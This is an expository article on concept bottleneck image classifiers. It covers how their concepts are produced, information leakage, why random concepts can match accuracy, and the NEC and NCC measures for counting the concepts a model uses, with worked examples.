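# Measuring how many concepts a concept bottleneck model actually uses

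## What a concept bottleneck model is and why its concepts are counted

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage scores the input on each concept in a fixed list, such as "striped wings" or "long beak". The second stage computes the prediction using only those scores, hence the word "bottleneck". A person can see which concepts led to a prediction, and can correct a wrong score to get a new prediction without retraining the model.

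Researchers used the same idea in 2009 to recognise faces and animals from human-chosen attributes, but neural networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon overtook these systems. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks and named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They tested it on grading knee arthritis from X-rays, using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on telling 200 bird species apart, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the birds, their best bottleneck model got about 20% of test images wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

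The field stayed small for a couple of years and then grew fast. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, including 2 from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. The standard case is an image classifier with a linear second stage, since more than 80% of the papers deal only with images and a linear layer is by far the most common second stage.

### From a photograph to a species

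CUB is a widely used collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. To classify a CUB photograph of a cactus wren, a concept bottleneck model first passes the pixels through its **backbone**, a pretrained network that turns the image into a feature vector z of d numbers. For ResNet-18, a small and common backbone, d is 512. The features help tell birds apart, but no single feature has a name or an obvious meaning.

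The **concept bottleneck layer** then turns z into K numbers called **concept logits**, written g(z), with one for each named concept. In most recent models the layer is a matrix multiplication, g(z) = W_c z, where W_c has one row for each concept. Developers usually rescale each logit to have mean zero and unit variance over the training images, so a value of 2 for "striped wings" means the image's logit is two standard deviations above the training average.

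Last comes the **final layer**. With C classes to choose from, it has a weight matrix W_F with C rows and K columns, plus a constant b_F for each class. The class scores are W_F g(z) + b_F, and the class with the highest score wins. Each concept adds its logit times its weight to a class's score, and that product is the concept's **contribution**. With invented numbers, and the constants set to zero, the arithmetic for two wren species looks like this:

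| Concept | Logit | Weight for cactus wren | Contribution | Weight for house wren | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped wings | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| long beak | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| white eyebrow stripe | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| red breast | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class score** | | | **3.8** | | **0.4** |

The model predicts a cactus wren, mostly because of the eyebrow stripe. The absence of a red breast also contributes, because its negative logit times a negative weight is positive. Suppose a birdwatcher sees no eyebrow stripe in the photograph and changes that logit from 2.0 to −1.0. The score for cactus wren becomes 0.8 and the score for house wren becomes 1.3, so the model now predicts a house wren. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, and correcting concepts at test time raised accuracy substantially on both of their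 tasks.

(Papers do not agree on the letters. Koh and colleagues use g for the whole path from pixels to concepts, Knab and colleagues use it for the backbone alone, and some papers write W_F with its rows and columns swapped.)

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the concept layer and the final layer. In independent training, the final layer learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted ones only at test time. In sequential training, the concept layer is trained first, and the final layer then learns from its outputs. Joint training fits both at once with a combined loss, so the concept scores can shift to improve the class prediction. The joint model was the most accurate on birds, but the fact that its concept scores can shift this way is also a reason for suspicion, as explained later.

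### Where the concepts come from

In the original models, people supplied the concepts and labelled every training image with them. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. Labelling at this scale is expensive, and nobody has done it for most image collections, so later methods get their concepts from other models.

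Some methods use a language model to list concepts and then use CLIP to detect them in images. CLIP is a vision-language model that maps images and phrases into the same vector space, so the similarity between an image and the phrase "long beak" can serve as a rough score for that concept.

- **LF-CBM**, from Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, prompts GPT-3 for the features that matter most in recognising each class and filters out duplicates and near-copies of the class names. It then trains a concept layer on any backbone so that each logit rises and falls with CLIP's similarity score.
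- **LaBo**, from Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, cuts them into short phrases ("brown head with white stripes") and picks a varied, discriminating subset for each class. CLIP's similarity is itself the concept score.
- **LM4CV**, from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, goes for a short list. It learns K vectors that separate the classes well, then replaces each one with the nearest phrase from a large language-model pool.

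CLIP's similarity scores often don't match what is in a picture, and language models propose concepts that can't be seen in an image, such as "loud music" in LF-CBM's lists. **VLG-CBM** (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) keeps the language-model list but checks it with an object detector that accepts free-text queries. The detector draws a box around each concept it finds. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never get a confident box and turns the remaining boxes into yes-or-no labels for training the concept layer.

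The last two methods reverse the order, first finding concepts already present in the backbone and then naming them. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few active units from a large set. Many of these units respond to one recognisable thing. **DN-CBM**, from Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) in *Discover-then-Name*, applies the autoencoder to CLIP's features, names each unit with the closest of 20,000 common English words, and uses the units directly as the bottleneck. **M-CBM**, from De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, works with any trained backbone. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each unit from images that do and do not activate it. Because the name is only a guess about what the unit responds to, GPT-4.1 then labels around 1,000 images for that concept,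 and a new concept layer learns from those labels.

These methods produce bottlenecks of very different sizes. For the same 200 bird species, LM4CV can run on 32 concepts in total, LF-CBM has 211, M-CBM has 278, and LaBo has 10,000 at its default setting.

### Dense and sparse final layers

The number of concepts that feed into a prediction depends on the final layer as well as the size of the bottleneck. In a dense final layer, every concept has a nonzero weight for every class. LM4CV has a dense final layer, so with 32 concepts each species score uses all 32. LaBo passes its weights through a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so with 10,000 concepts each species score is a sum of 10,000 contributions.

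In a sparse final layer, most of the weights are exactly zero. Training produces these zeros by adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which removes concepts that don't improve the predictions enough to offset it. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty so that each class kept between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. Their model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has 4,505 concepts, so more than 99% of the weights for each class are zero. A sparse layer is appealing because the list of concepts can be long enough to cover all 1,000 classes while each class depends on a small part of it.

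Making the final layer sparse lowers accuracy, by an amount that varies between datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues also put a sparse final layer on ordinary networks with no concepts. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 76.0% on the bird dataset and from 70.1% to 58.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of very small images in 100 classes.

The concept scores can also be sparse, so that most concepts score zero for any given image. DN-CBM does some of this through its autoencoder. Knab and colleagues found few systematic comparisons between the two kinds of sparsity, and it is still unclear which is more useful to a reader.

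### Information leakage

Concept bottleneck models are designed to make predictions based on what their concepts mean. This fails when there is information leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information about the class that the named concepts do not contain.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration, using handwritten digits. A model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after every 4 and 5 had been removed from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a classifier using the true concept labels could do no better than 50%. The model reached 69%, even though its concept scores had not been trained to help with the task. Training was sequential, and the concept network was finished before the task was introduced.

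The extra 19 points came from the scores being continuous. The probability for "is a 4" is never exactly zero. It depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so a 7 and an 8, which lie at different distances, get different scores. The second stage got information about the digit's general shape from the "is a 4" score, which had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images. Position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

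Let C_i be the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i the model's score for it, and Y the class. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A or B reduces uncertainty about the other. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where the score contains more information about the class than the true concept does, or I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y). In the digit example, the concept is always false, so I(C_i; Y) is zero and any information in the score about whether the digit is odd or even is leakage. The paper distinguishes this from inter-concept leakage, where the score for one concept contains information about another.

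Leakage is harder to spot with realistic concepts, since the concept usually has some real connection to the class. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model raised its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A user who read that explanation would be misled about the role of age. Among the methods above, LF-CBM leaks strongly in the tests that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports, again because its final layer extracts class information from continuous scores. Most models in the field use continuous scores.

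Rounding every score to yes or no helps only partly. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the digit images than one would expect.

### Two reasons to count

A person can check only a few concepts per decision. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a study in which participants marked the concepts they recognised in a photograph, then used an explanation to work out what a model had predicted. Going from 16 concepts to 32 raised the time per image from 27.5 to 46.2 seconds and made participants worse at recognising the concepts. They matched the model's output about 64% of the time whether they were given 8, 16 or 32 concepts. When asked how many they would like, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The study does not establish a right number, and preferences are weak evidence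 about what makes an explanation useful, but it suggests that a list of several hundred concepts is far too long for a person to read.

The number of concepts has to be restricted in the model itself, because showing the user only the top five concepts doesn't stop the model from relying on others. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the bird data by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class and checking how many predictions changed. For LF-CBM 49% changed, for LaBo 81%, and for LM4CV 98%, so the five concepts shown would often not have produced the prediction they were supposed to explain. For VLG-CBM only 0.12% changed, which is unsurprising because its developers had already trained it to use about five concepts per class, so the deletion removed almost nothing.

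The other reason to count concepts is leakage. Each additional concept score can carry information that the concepts don't name. Mahinpei and colleagues built bottlenecks from meaningless random concepts and found that leakage grew with the number of concepts. Yan and colleagues found that a bottleneck built from enough random words classifies birds as well as one built from GPT-3's descriptions.

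Measuring leakage directly requires each concept's true value, because the definition above compares the model's score with that value. Concept lists produced by GPT-3 or an autoencoder usually come without true values. De Santis and colleagues give this as a reason to control the number of concepts instead, which needs no concept labels. Two such counts are now in use. NEC is the average number of nonzero weights per class, and NCC is the average number of concepts needed to account for most of a class score.

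Neither is yet routine. Knab and colleagues observe that many papers report accuracy without accounting for the size of the concept set, which favours models with the most concepts. In November 2026, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues) found that researchers still judge these models mostly by task accuracy and concept accuracy, and that evaluations often ignore how many concepts a model has.

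## Why accuracy alone cannot rank these models

The finding that enough random words can match GPT-3's descriptions comes from a simple experiment. Yan and colleagues drew between one and five words at random from the English vocabulary, treated each string as a concept, scored it against every image with CLIP and trained a dense final layer on the scores. They then did the same with GPT-3's concepts. The accuracies (in %) on four of their eight image collections were:

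| Dataset | Classes | Random words, K = 4 | GPT-3, K = 4 | Random words, K = 512 | GPT-3, K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 31.3 | 60.3 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10.2 | 16.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 75.1 | 75.1 |

With four concepts, models using GPT-3's list are far more accurate than models using random words on all four datasets. With 512, their lead is about three points on the bird dataset and less than one on the other three. On the bird dataset, cutting the random words from 512 to 256 reduced accuracy only slightly, but cutting them to 64 reduced it sharply.

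They also tried phrases made of one to three random colours followed by "wings", such as "red wings". These phrases at least describe birds, and they gave higher accuracy than the random words in small bottlenecks but lower accuracy in large ones. So at large K, sensible but similar concepts can give lower accuracy than varied gibberish.

The version of CLIP in these tests turns each image into 512 features, so scores along 512 perpendicular directions contain all the information in those features. Yan and colleagues conjectured that random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions in CLIP's feature space. Phrases about coloured wings point in similar directions, so they miss much of the space.

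### A bound on what random concepts lose

Srivastava and colleagues formalized this explanation in Theorem 4.1 of their VLG-CBM paper. The theorem concerns how well a bottleneck of random concepts can copy a classifier without one.

Any linear score computed directly from the features z has the form f(z) = wᵀz + b. A model with a random concept layer can be fitted to this score. Each entry of the layer's weight matrix W_c is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so each "concept" is a random direction. A final layer combines the K concept logits into f̃(z) = w̃ᵀW_c z + b̃, with w̃ and b̃ chosen to approximate f as closely as possible. The theorem assumes that the features' covariance matrix Σ is positive definite, meaning that the features vary in every direction. The largest eigenvalue of Σ, λ_max, is the variance in the direction where the features vary most.

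Let E(K) be the squared difference between f and its best copy, averaged over images and over random draws of W_c. Then:

- E(K) ≤ λ_max (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² when K < d
- E(K) = 0 when K ≥ d

CLIP's ResNet-50 version produces d = 1024 features, so with K = 256 random concepts the bound is (1 − 256/1024) λ_max‖w‖² = 0.75 λ_max‖w‖². With 512 concepts the bound falls to 0.5 λ_max‖w‖², and with 1,024 the copy is exact. For a model with many classes, the same argument applies to each class score, and the errors add up.

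### Why the bound holds

Fix one draw of W_c. The difference between f and f̃ is (w − W_cᵀw̃)ᵀz plus a constant. The average of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, and the right choice of b̃ makes the mean zero. That leaves the variance:

(w − W_cᵀw̃)ᵀ Σ (w − W_cᵀw̃)

Choosing w̃ to minimise this expression is an ordinary least-squares problem. The features' variance in any direction is at most λ_max, so the expression is at most λ_max ‖w − W_cᵀw̃‖².

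As w̃ varies, W_cᵀw̃ ranges over all linear combinations of the K random directions, which form a K-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. The point in that subspace nearest to w is the projection of w onto it, so the error comes from the component of w orthogonal to the subspace.

The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so all orientations of the subspace relative to w are equally likely. The average is therefore the same if the subspace is fixed and w is rotated at random. The proof does this with a QR factorisation, W_cᵀ = QR, where Q is a uniformly random rotation and R has nonzero entries only in its first K rows. After the rotation, the subspace is spanned by the first K coordinate axes, and w has become Qᵀw, a random point on a sphere of radius ‖w‖. Its d squared coordinates sum to ‖w‖², so by symmetry each averages ‖w‖²/d. The part outside the subspace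 has d − K of these coordinates, so its squared length averages (1 − K/d)‖w‖². Multiplying by λ_max gives the bound.

The same rule in three dimensions says that a random plane captures, on average, two thirds of an arrow's squared length.

When K is at least d, the random directions span the feature space with probability 1. The pseudo-inverse W_c⁺ of W_c then recovers the features from the concept logits, so W_c⁺W_c z = z for every z. The final layer can therefore undo the concept layer and apply the original classifier. Setting w̃ = (W_c⁺)ᵀw and b̃ = b gives f̃(z) = wᵀW_c⁺W_c z + b = f(z).

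(The paper's appendix uses λ_max for the largest eigenvalue of Σ^(1/2) instead of Σ, which is why the bound there contains λ_max².)

This last step works for any concept layer whose rows span the feature space, whatever the concepts are named and even if they are neither random nor perpendicular. LF-CBM's 4,505 ImageNet concepts outnumber its backbone's 2,048 features, and LaBo's 10,000 bird concepts outnumber its CLIP features many times over. If those concepts span the feature space, an unrestricted dense final layer could use them to copy any linear classifier exactly, so its accuracy would not show whether the names were right.

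### What the theorem leaves out

The bound is on squared error, but accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so the scores can be far off without changing the prediction. The final layer in a real model also learns from the class labels, so it may find a better classifier using the available concepts than the closest copy of f.

The bound can also be very loose. It is exact if the features vary equally in all directions, but real features vary far more in some directions than in others, and then λ_max overstates most of the error. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) work out an extreme case in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. If the features all lie in an m-dimensional subspace, with m smaller than d, then m random concepts are enough for exact recovery, by the same pseudo-inverse argument applied within the subspace. For example, if a network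 has 1,024 features but only 100 independent directions of variation, 100 random concepts are enough to recover all 1,024 features exactly.

Features are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also use a result about random projections of curved surfaces. The number of random concepts needed to roughly preserve all distances between points grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m, but only with the logarithm of d. However, recovering the features from such a projection may require a nonlinear second stage, and most concept bottleneck models have a linear one.

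A more important gap for anyone counting concepts is that the theorem assumes a dense final layer, where the best w̃ will usually give a nonzero weight to all K concepts. The theorem does not directly cover sparse layers, which can be trained to use only a few concepts per class from a large random pool. If the features vary equally in every direction and d = 1024, five random directions fixed in advance capture about 0.5% of ‖w‖² on average, while the five best-aligned directions from a pool of 1,024 capture roughly 5%. That is still a small share, and only an experiment can show how much the increase improves accuracy.

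### Random phrases in flat models and trees

Wang and Paschke (2026) repeated the random-word test on CIFAR-10 in *Concept Flow Models*, using the same 512-feature version of CLIP. They compared an ordinary, or flat, concept bottleneck model with a tree. In the tree, a photograph of a cat might first go to "animals" rather than "vehicles", then to "domesticated", and then to "cat". Each branching point, or node, uses its own concepts to give each branch a probability. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, up to a learned constant.

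Both models got the same total number of random phrases, but the tree had to divide its phrases among four nodes. A linear classifier trained directly on the features reaches about 94.6% accuracy.

| Random phrases in total | Flat model (%) | Tree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
| 16 | 72.0 | 41.9 |
| 32 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| 64 | 89.8 | 76.0 |
| 128 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| 256 | 92.3 | 88.9 |
| 512 | 92.6 | 90.4 |

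With 64 phrases, K/d is one eighth, so Theorem 4.1 only bounds the error at 87.5% of λ_max‖w‖², and even that is only a guide because the phrases aren't Gaussian draws. The flat model's accuracy is still within five points of that of the classifier with no bottleneck. Telling ten everyday categories apart evidently takes much less information than reproducing that classifier's scores. This also explains why 64 random phrases do so well here when 64 random words did badly on 200 species of bird.

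Wang and Paschke argue that trees resist this effect. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that a linear classifier can perfectly separate the classes using the original features. A flat model with on the order of d random concepts then keeps the classes separable with high probability. In a tree with m nodes, each node has its own separation problem and needs on the order of d concepts to solve it, so the whole tree needs on the order of md. Their argument for the proposition is informal, and the proposition concerns perfect separation, which the flat model doesn't need in order to reach 90% accuracy.

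Their experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that the tree does worse because each of its decisions uses fewer concepts. A tree with 16 random phrases at every node has 64 in total and scores 76%. A flat model with 16 in total scored 72% in one set of runs and 77% in another. With 32 per node, the tree reaches 86%, against 84% to 85% for a flat model with 32. With 60 phrases in total, accuracy is 88% for a single node and 54% for nine, which fits this explanation. A tree is therefore another way of restricting the number of concepts, and giving it enough of them removes most of the protection.

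### Models that tie on accuracy

The same paper shows that two models with nearly the same accuracy can depend on the content of their concepts to very different degrees. With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, LaBo, the flat model, scored 90.9% and the tree scored 91.6%. When Wang and Paschke replaced the meaningful concepts with random phrases, LaBo still scored 89.2%, but the tree fell to 76.5%.

The ImageNet experiments used 1,000 concepts, about twice the number of features. LaBo and the tree both scored 72.9%. PCBM, an earlier method that here took its concepts from a public database of word associations, scored 73.1%. A flat model with random phrases scored 72.8%, and the classifier with no bottleneck scored 73.0%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

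Accuracy is more informative when a task is hard and K is below d. On CUB with 400 concepts, LaBo reached 65.1% and random phrases only 52.2%. Yan and colleagues' results suggest a much smaller gap, since they saw little loss even with 256 random words. The discrepancy may be partly due to training, because Yan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 passes through the data, while Wang and Paschke stopped at 200 or earlier. The theorem describes the best possible final layer, and a layer trained too briefly can make random concepts look weaker than they are.

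Schmalwasser and colleagues compared PCBM, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM with random directions at matching bottleneck sizes on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and an artificial dataset called Elements. The trained concept layers were only marginally more accurate than the random ones. As K grew, the original features became steadily easier to reconstruct from the random scores, as the pseudo-inverse argument predicts.

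Elements allows a closer check because every image shows one object with a known colour, shape and texture, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how often each model's concept scores were right. They then replaced the trained final layer with a fixed one that correctly maps true concepts to classes.

| Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Accuracy, trained final layer (%) | Accuracy, correct rule (%) |
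|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, concepts learned from matching images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PCBM, concepts learned from very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| LF-CBM with CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| VLG-CBM | 85 | 100 | 4 |

All four models have essentially perfect ordinary accuracy, but only the first model's concepts match their names. In the other three, the trained final layer learned to predict the classes from faulty concept scores, which the correct rule could not do. With the correct rule, VLG-CBM's accuracy is 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. Its concept accuracy of 85% is weak evidence that it recognizes the concepts, because most concepts are absent from any one image and a model can score well by mostly answering "no".

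This test is harsh for VLG-CBM because its object detector was trained on natural photographs and performs poorly on geometric shapes against a white background. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method labels birds, but readers could not have detected the problem from accuracy alone.

### Random concepts with a sparse final layer

Most of the experiments so far did not limit how many concepts each class could use. Srivastava and colleagues trained a sparse final layer on a pool of 1,024 random directions for CIFAR-10, using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They varied NEC, the average number of nonzero weights per class, and plotted the resulting accuracy next to that of LF-CBM and VLG-CBM.

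When NEC is large, the random concepts come close to the best accuracy available. As NEC falls, they lose accuracy quickly. LF-CBM loses some too, while VLG-CBM hardly changes. The figures behind the comparison are:

| Concept layer | Accuracy at NEC = 5 (%) | Mean accuracy over NEC = 5 to 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.55 | 77.45 |
| LF-CBM | 84.05 | 85.43 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 88.63 |

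At five concepts per class (NEC = 5), VLG-CBM leads the random layer by 21 points. Its average lead across the other five settings (10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) is about 9 points. A small concept budget therefore separates the models far better than a large one.

Random concepts reach 67.55% accuracy at NEC = 5, while guessing would give 10%. This is partly because NEC counts concepts per class. With five concepts each, ten classes can use as many as 50 different random directions, which the final layer selects from a pool of 1,024. An accuracy of 70% at NEC = 5 on this dataset would be poor evidence of meaningful concepts, because random ones do nearly as well.

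Random directions are also a fairly mild test, because they are generated without any information about the classes. De Santis and colleagues found that random words can give correct predictions with only one or two concepts if the training labels tie each word to particular classes. A later section covers this problem.

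## Choosing what to count

The budget of five concepts per class in the CIFAR-10 comparison above was a limit on NEC, which counts nonzero weights. Several other ways to count the concepts a model uses are also reasonable, and two of them give 3,000 and 8.8 for one ImageNet model described below.

### One model, several answers

Take a model with six concepts, three classes and no constants. For one image, its logits, weights and contributions are:

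| Concept | Logit | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Contribution A | Contribution B | Contribution C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Score** | | | | | **5.1** | **−0.75** | **1.11** |

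The model predicts class A. Depending on the question, it uses anywhere from 1.8 to 6 concepts:

| Count | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck size (K) | 6 | How many concepts does the model score? |
| Used vocabulary | 6 | How many concepts can affect any prediction? |
| Concepts affecting any class for this image | 6 | How many concept scores do this image's class scores depend on? |
| NEC | 3 | How many concepts can affect the score of an average class? |
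| NCC at 95%, all classes | 2.33 | How many concepts make up nearly all of a class score, averaged over classes? |
| NCC at 95%, predicted class only | 2 | How many concepts make up nearly all of the winning score? |
| Concepts covering 80% of positive contributions, predicted class | 2 | How many concepts supply most of the evidence for the prediction? |
| Exponential of the entropy, predicted class | 1.8 | How concentrated is the winning score on a few concepts? |

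The **used vocabulary** is the number of concepts with a nonzero weight for at least one class. All six concepts qualify here, so it equals K. In larger models it is often smaller than K, because a sparse final layer can give some concepts zero weight for every class.

### Counting nonzero weights

NEC depends only on the final layer's weights. If W_{r,k} is the weight of concept k for class r, Srivastava and colleagues define it as

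NEC = (1/C) Σ_r Σ_k 1{W_{r,k} ≠ 0}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, class A has three nonzero weights, class B has one and class C has five, so NEC is 9/3 = 3.

A third argument for using the number of effective concepts (NEC), besides limiting leakage and keeping explanations short, is that it puts two kinds of model on one scale. Some developers had used a short concept list with a dense final layer, and others a long list with a sparse layer, without a standard way to report how sparse it was. NEC works for both, and for a dense layer it equals K, the number of concepts in the list.

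Two models with the same NEC can use very different total numbers of concepts. At NEC = 5, a dense model for 200 bird species has five concepts, which all the species must share. A sparse model can give each species its own five, for up to 1,000 in total. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a short overall list of concepts can leave out important ones.

NEC also ignores how large each weight is. Concept 5 adds only 0.1 to class A's score of 5.1, but it counts as much as concept 1, which adds 4. Contributions are also uneven in real explanations. When VLG-CBM, trained to NEC = 5, identified a photograph of a bobolink, "black v on the back" contributed 4.30, a striped head 1.94 and a black head and back 0.27. The remaining concepts together added about 0.11.

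In NEC, even a weight of 0.000001 counts as a whole concept. This is a practical problem because general-purpose training methods such as Adam often leave tiny weights where specialised solvers produce exact zeros. Computing NEC for a model trained with these methods requires choosing a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero.

### What a limit on NEC allows

Because NEC is an average, it can hide differences between classes. A model with 200 classes and NEC = 5 has 1,000 nonzero weights. If it has enough concepts, 199 classes could have one nonzero weight each and the last could have 801.

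In real models, nonzero weights are spread much more evenly across classes than that. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the number of nonzero weights per class for two VLG-CBM models trained to NEC = 5, one on CUB and one on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. Most classes have around five, and a few have more.

A limit on NEC also caps the used vocabulary. A model with C classes has C × NEC nonzero weights, and every used concept has at least one of them, so the used vocabulary cannot exceed C × NEC. At NEC = 5, the cap is 5,000 concepts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 15 for a model with three classes, and five for a yes-or-no classifier with a single output.

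De Santis and colleagues object that the number of classes is a poor guide to how many concepts a model needs. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled fruit and pineapples growing in a field. Concepts that help with one kind of photograph may be useless for the other, so the class may need many concepts even though each photograph needs only a few of them.

### Counting contributions

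NCC, which De Santis and colleagues introduced in March 2026, counts the concepts that matter for each image instead of the weights a class has available. It has one setting, the coverage level τ, which is the share of a class score that the counted concepts must explain. The calculation has four steps:

1. For image i, class r and concept k, take the size of the contribution, ignoring its sign: u = |logit of k × weight of k for r|.
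2. Sort these values from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up from the top until the running total reaches at least τ times the sum of all K values. The number of concepts this takes is κ.
4. Average κ over all N images and all C classes.

As a formula, with u_(s) for the s-th largest value:

NCC_τ = (1/(N·C)) Σ_i Σ_r min{κ : u_(1) + … + u_(κ) ≥ τ Σ_k u_k}

In the example, the absolute contributions for class A are 4, 1 and 0.1, which sum to 5.1, and 95% of that is 4.845. The two largest add up to 5, so class A needs two concepts. Class B has a single contribution and needs one. For class C, the sorted values are 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.16 and 0.05, which sum to 2.31. The first three add up to 2.1, less than the required 2.19, so class C needs four. The mean across the three classes is 2.33 concepts.

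The count must use absolute values because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Class C's score is 1.11, and its two largest positive contributions add up to 1.5. A count based on signed values would stop after those two concepts, since their sum already exceeds the score, and would miss concept 6, which lowers the score by 0.6.

For a dense model, NCC can be very large. Srivastava and colleagues show an explanation from LaBo in which each of the top five concepts contributes 0.02 and the rest together contribute 41.25. Covering 95% of that score would take more than 1,500 concepts.

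### Full coverage gives NEC

De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC equals NEC when τ = 1, provided that no concept with a nonzero weight has a logit of exactly zero.

Let m_r be the number of nonzero weights for class r. A concept contributes to the class only if its weight is nonzero, and then it contributes on every image because its logit is also nonzero. So for every image, exactly m_r of the absolute contributions are positive and the other K − m_r are zero.

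Sorting puts the positive values first. Full coverage requires the entire sum, so every positive value must be included and κ = m_r for every image. Averaging over images and classes gives (1/C) Σ_r m_r, which is the definition of NEC. In the example, full coverage takes 3, 1 and 5 concepts, for a mean of 3.

The condition on logits is reasonable for continuous scores, which almost never equal zero. It can fail for models with sparse concept scores, such as those taken directly from an autoencoder. If concept 1 had a logit of zero in the example, full coverage would need only two concepts for class A and four for class C, so the mean would fall to 2.33 while NEC stayed at 3. A zero logit can only remove contributions, so NCC at full coverage is never higher than NEC.

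Lowering the coverage level can't raise the count, so NCC at 95% is also at most NEC. A model trained to NCC = 5 therefore has an NEC of at least 5, and usually more. NCC = 5 is a looser budget than NEC = 5, so accuracy should be higher under it.

### The coverage level

De Santis and colleagues use 95% coverage. Other levels give different counts for the example:

| Coverage | Class A | Class B | Class C | Mean |
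|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 99% | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.00 |

A slightly different coverage threshold can change the count for a single image. In the bobolink explanation, the top two concepts account for about 94% of the total, so the count is two at 90% coverage and three at 95%.

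With a higher coverage level τ, the omitted concepts are less likely to decide the prediction. Leaving them out changes a class score by at most (1 − τ) times the sum of its absolute contributions. At 95% coverage, that is at most 0.26 for class A and 0.12 for class C. Class A leads by 3.99, so the omitted concepts can't change the predicted class.

That guarantee is weaker when large contributions cancel. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' examples, LM4CV has five concepts, which contribute 382.61, 95.61, 51.36, −36.48 and −243.90 to the predicted class's score. The absolute values sum to about 810, but the signed values sum to only 249. Four concepts cover 95% of the absolute total, but the one left out (a broad tail "shorter than other pelican species") lowers the score by 36, or about 15% of its final value.

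### All classes or only the predicted one

The formula averages over every class. De Santis and colleagues note that one can instead compute NCC for the predicted class alone, which gives 2 rather than 2.33 in the example.

The predicted-class version is closer to what a user sees, since an explanation usually lists the concepts behind the predicted class. With 1,000 classes, the standard version almost entirely reflects classes the model didn't predict, many of which were never plausible predictions. But a prediction depends on the scores of other high-scoring classes too. To understand why the model predicted A rather than C, a user would also need the four concepts that make up most of C's score.

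The predicted-class count is probably lower in most trained models. A few concepts with high logits tend to dominate the winning class's score, while a losing class may have only small contributions of similar size. This isn't guaranteed, since class B in the example lost and needs just one concept.

### Where zero lies

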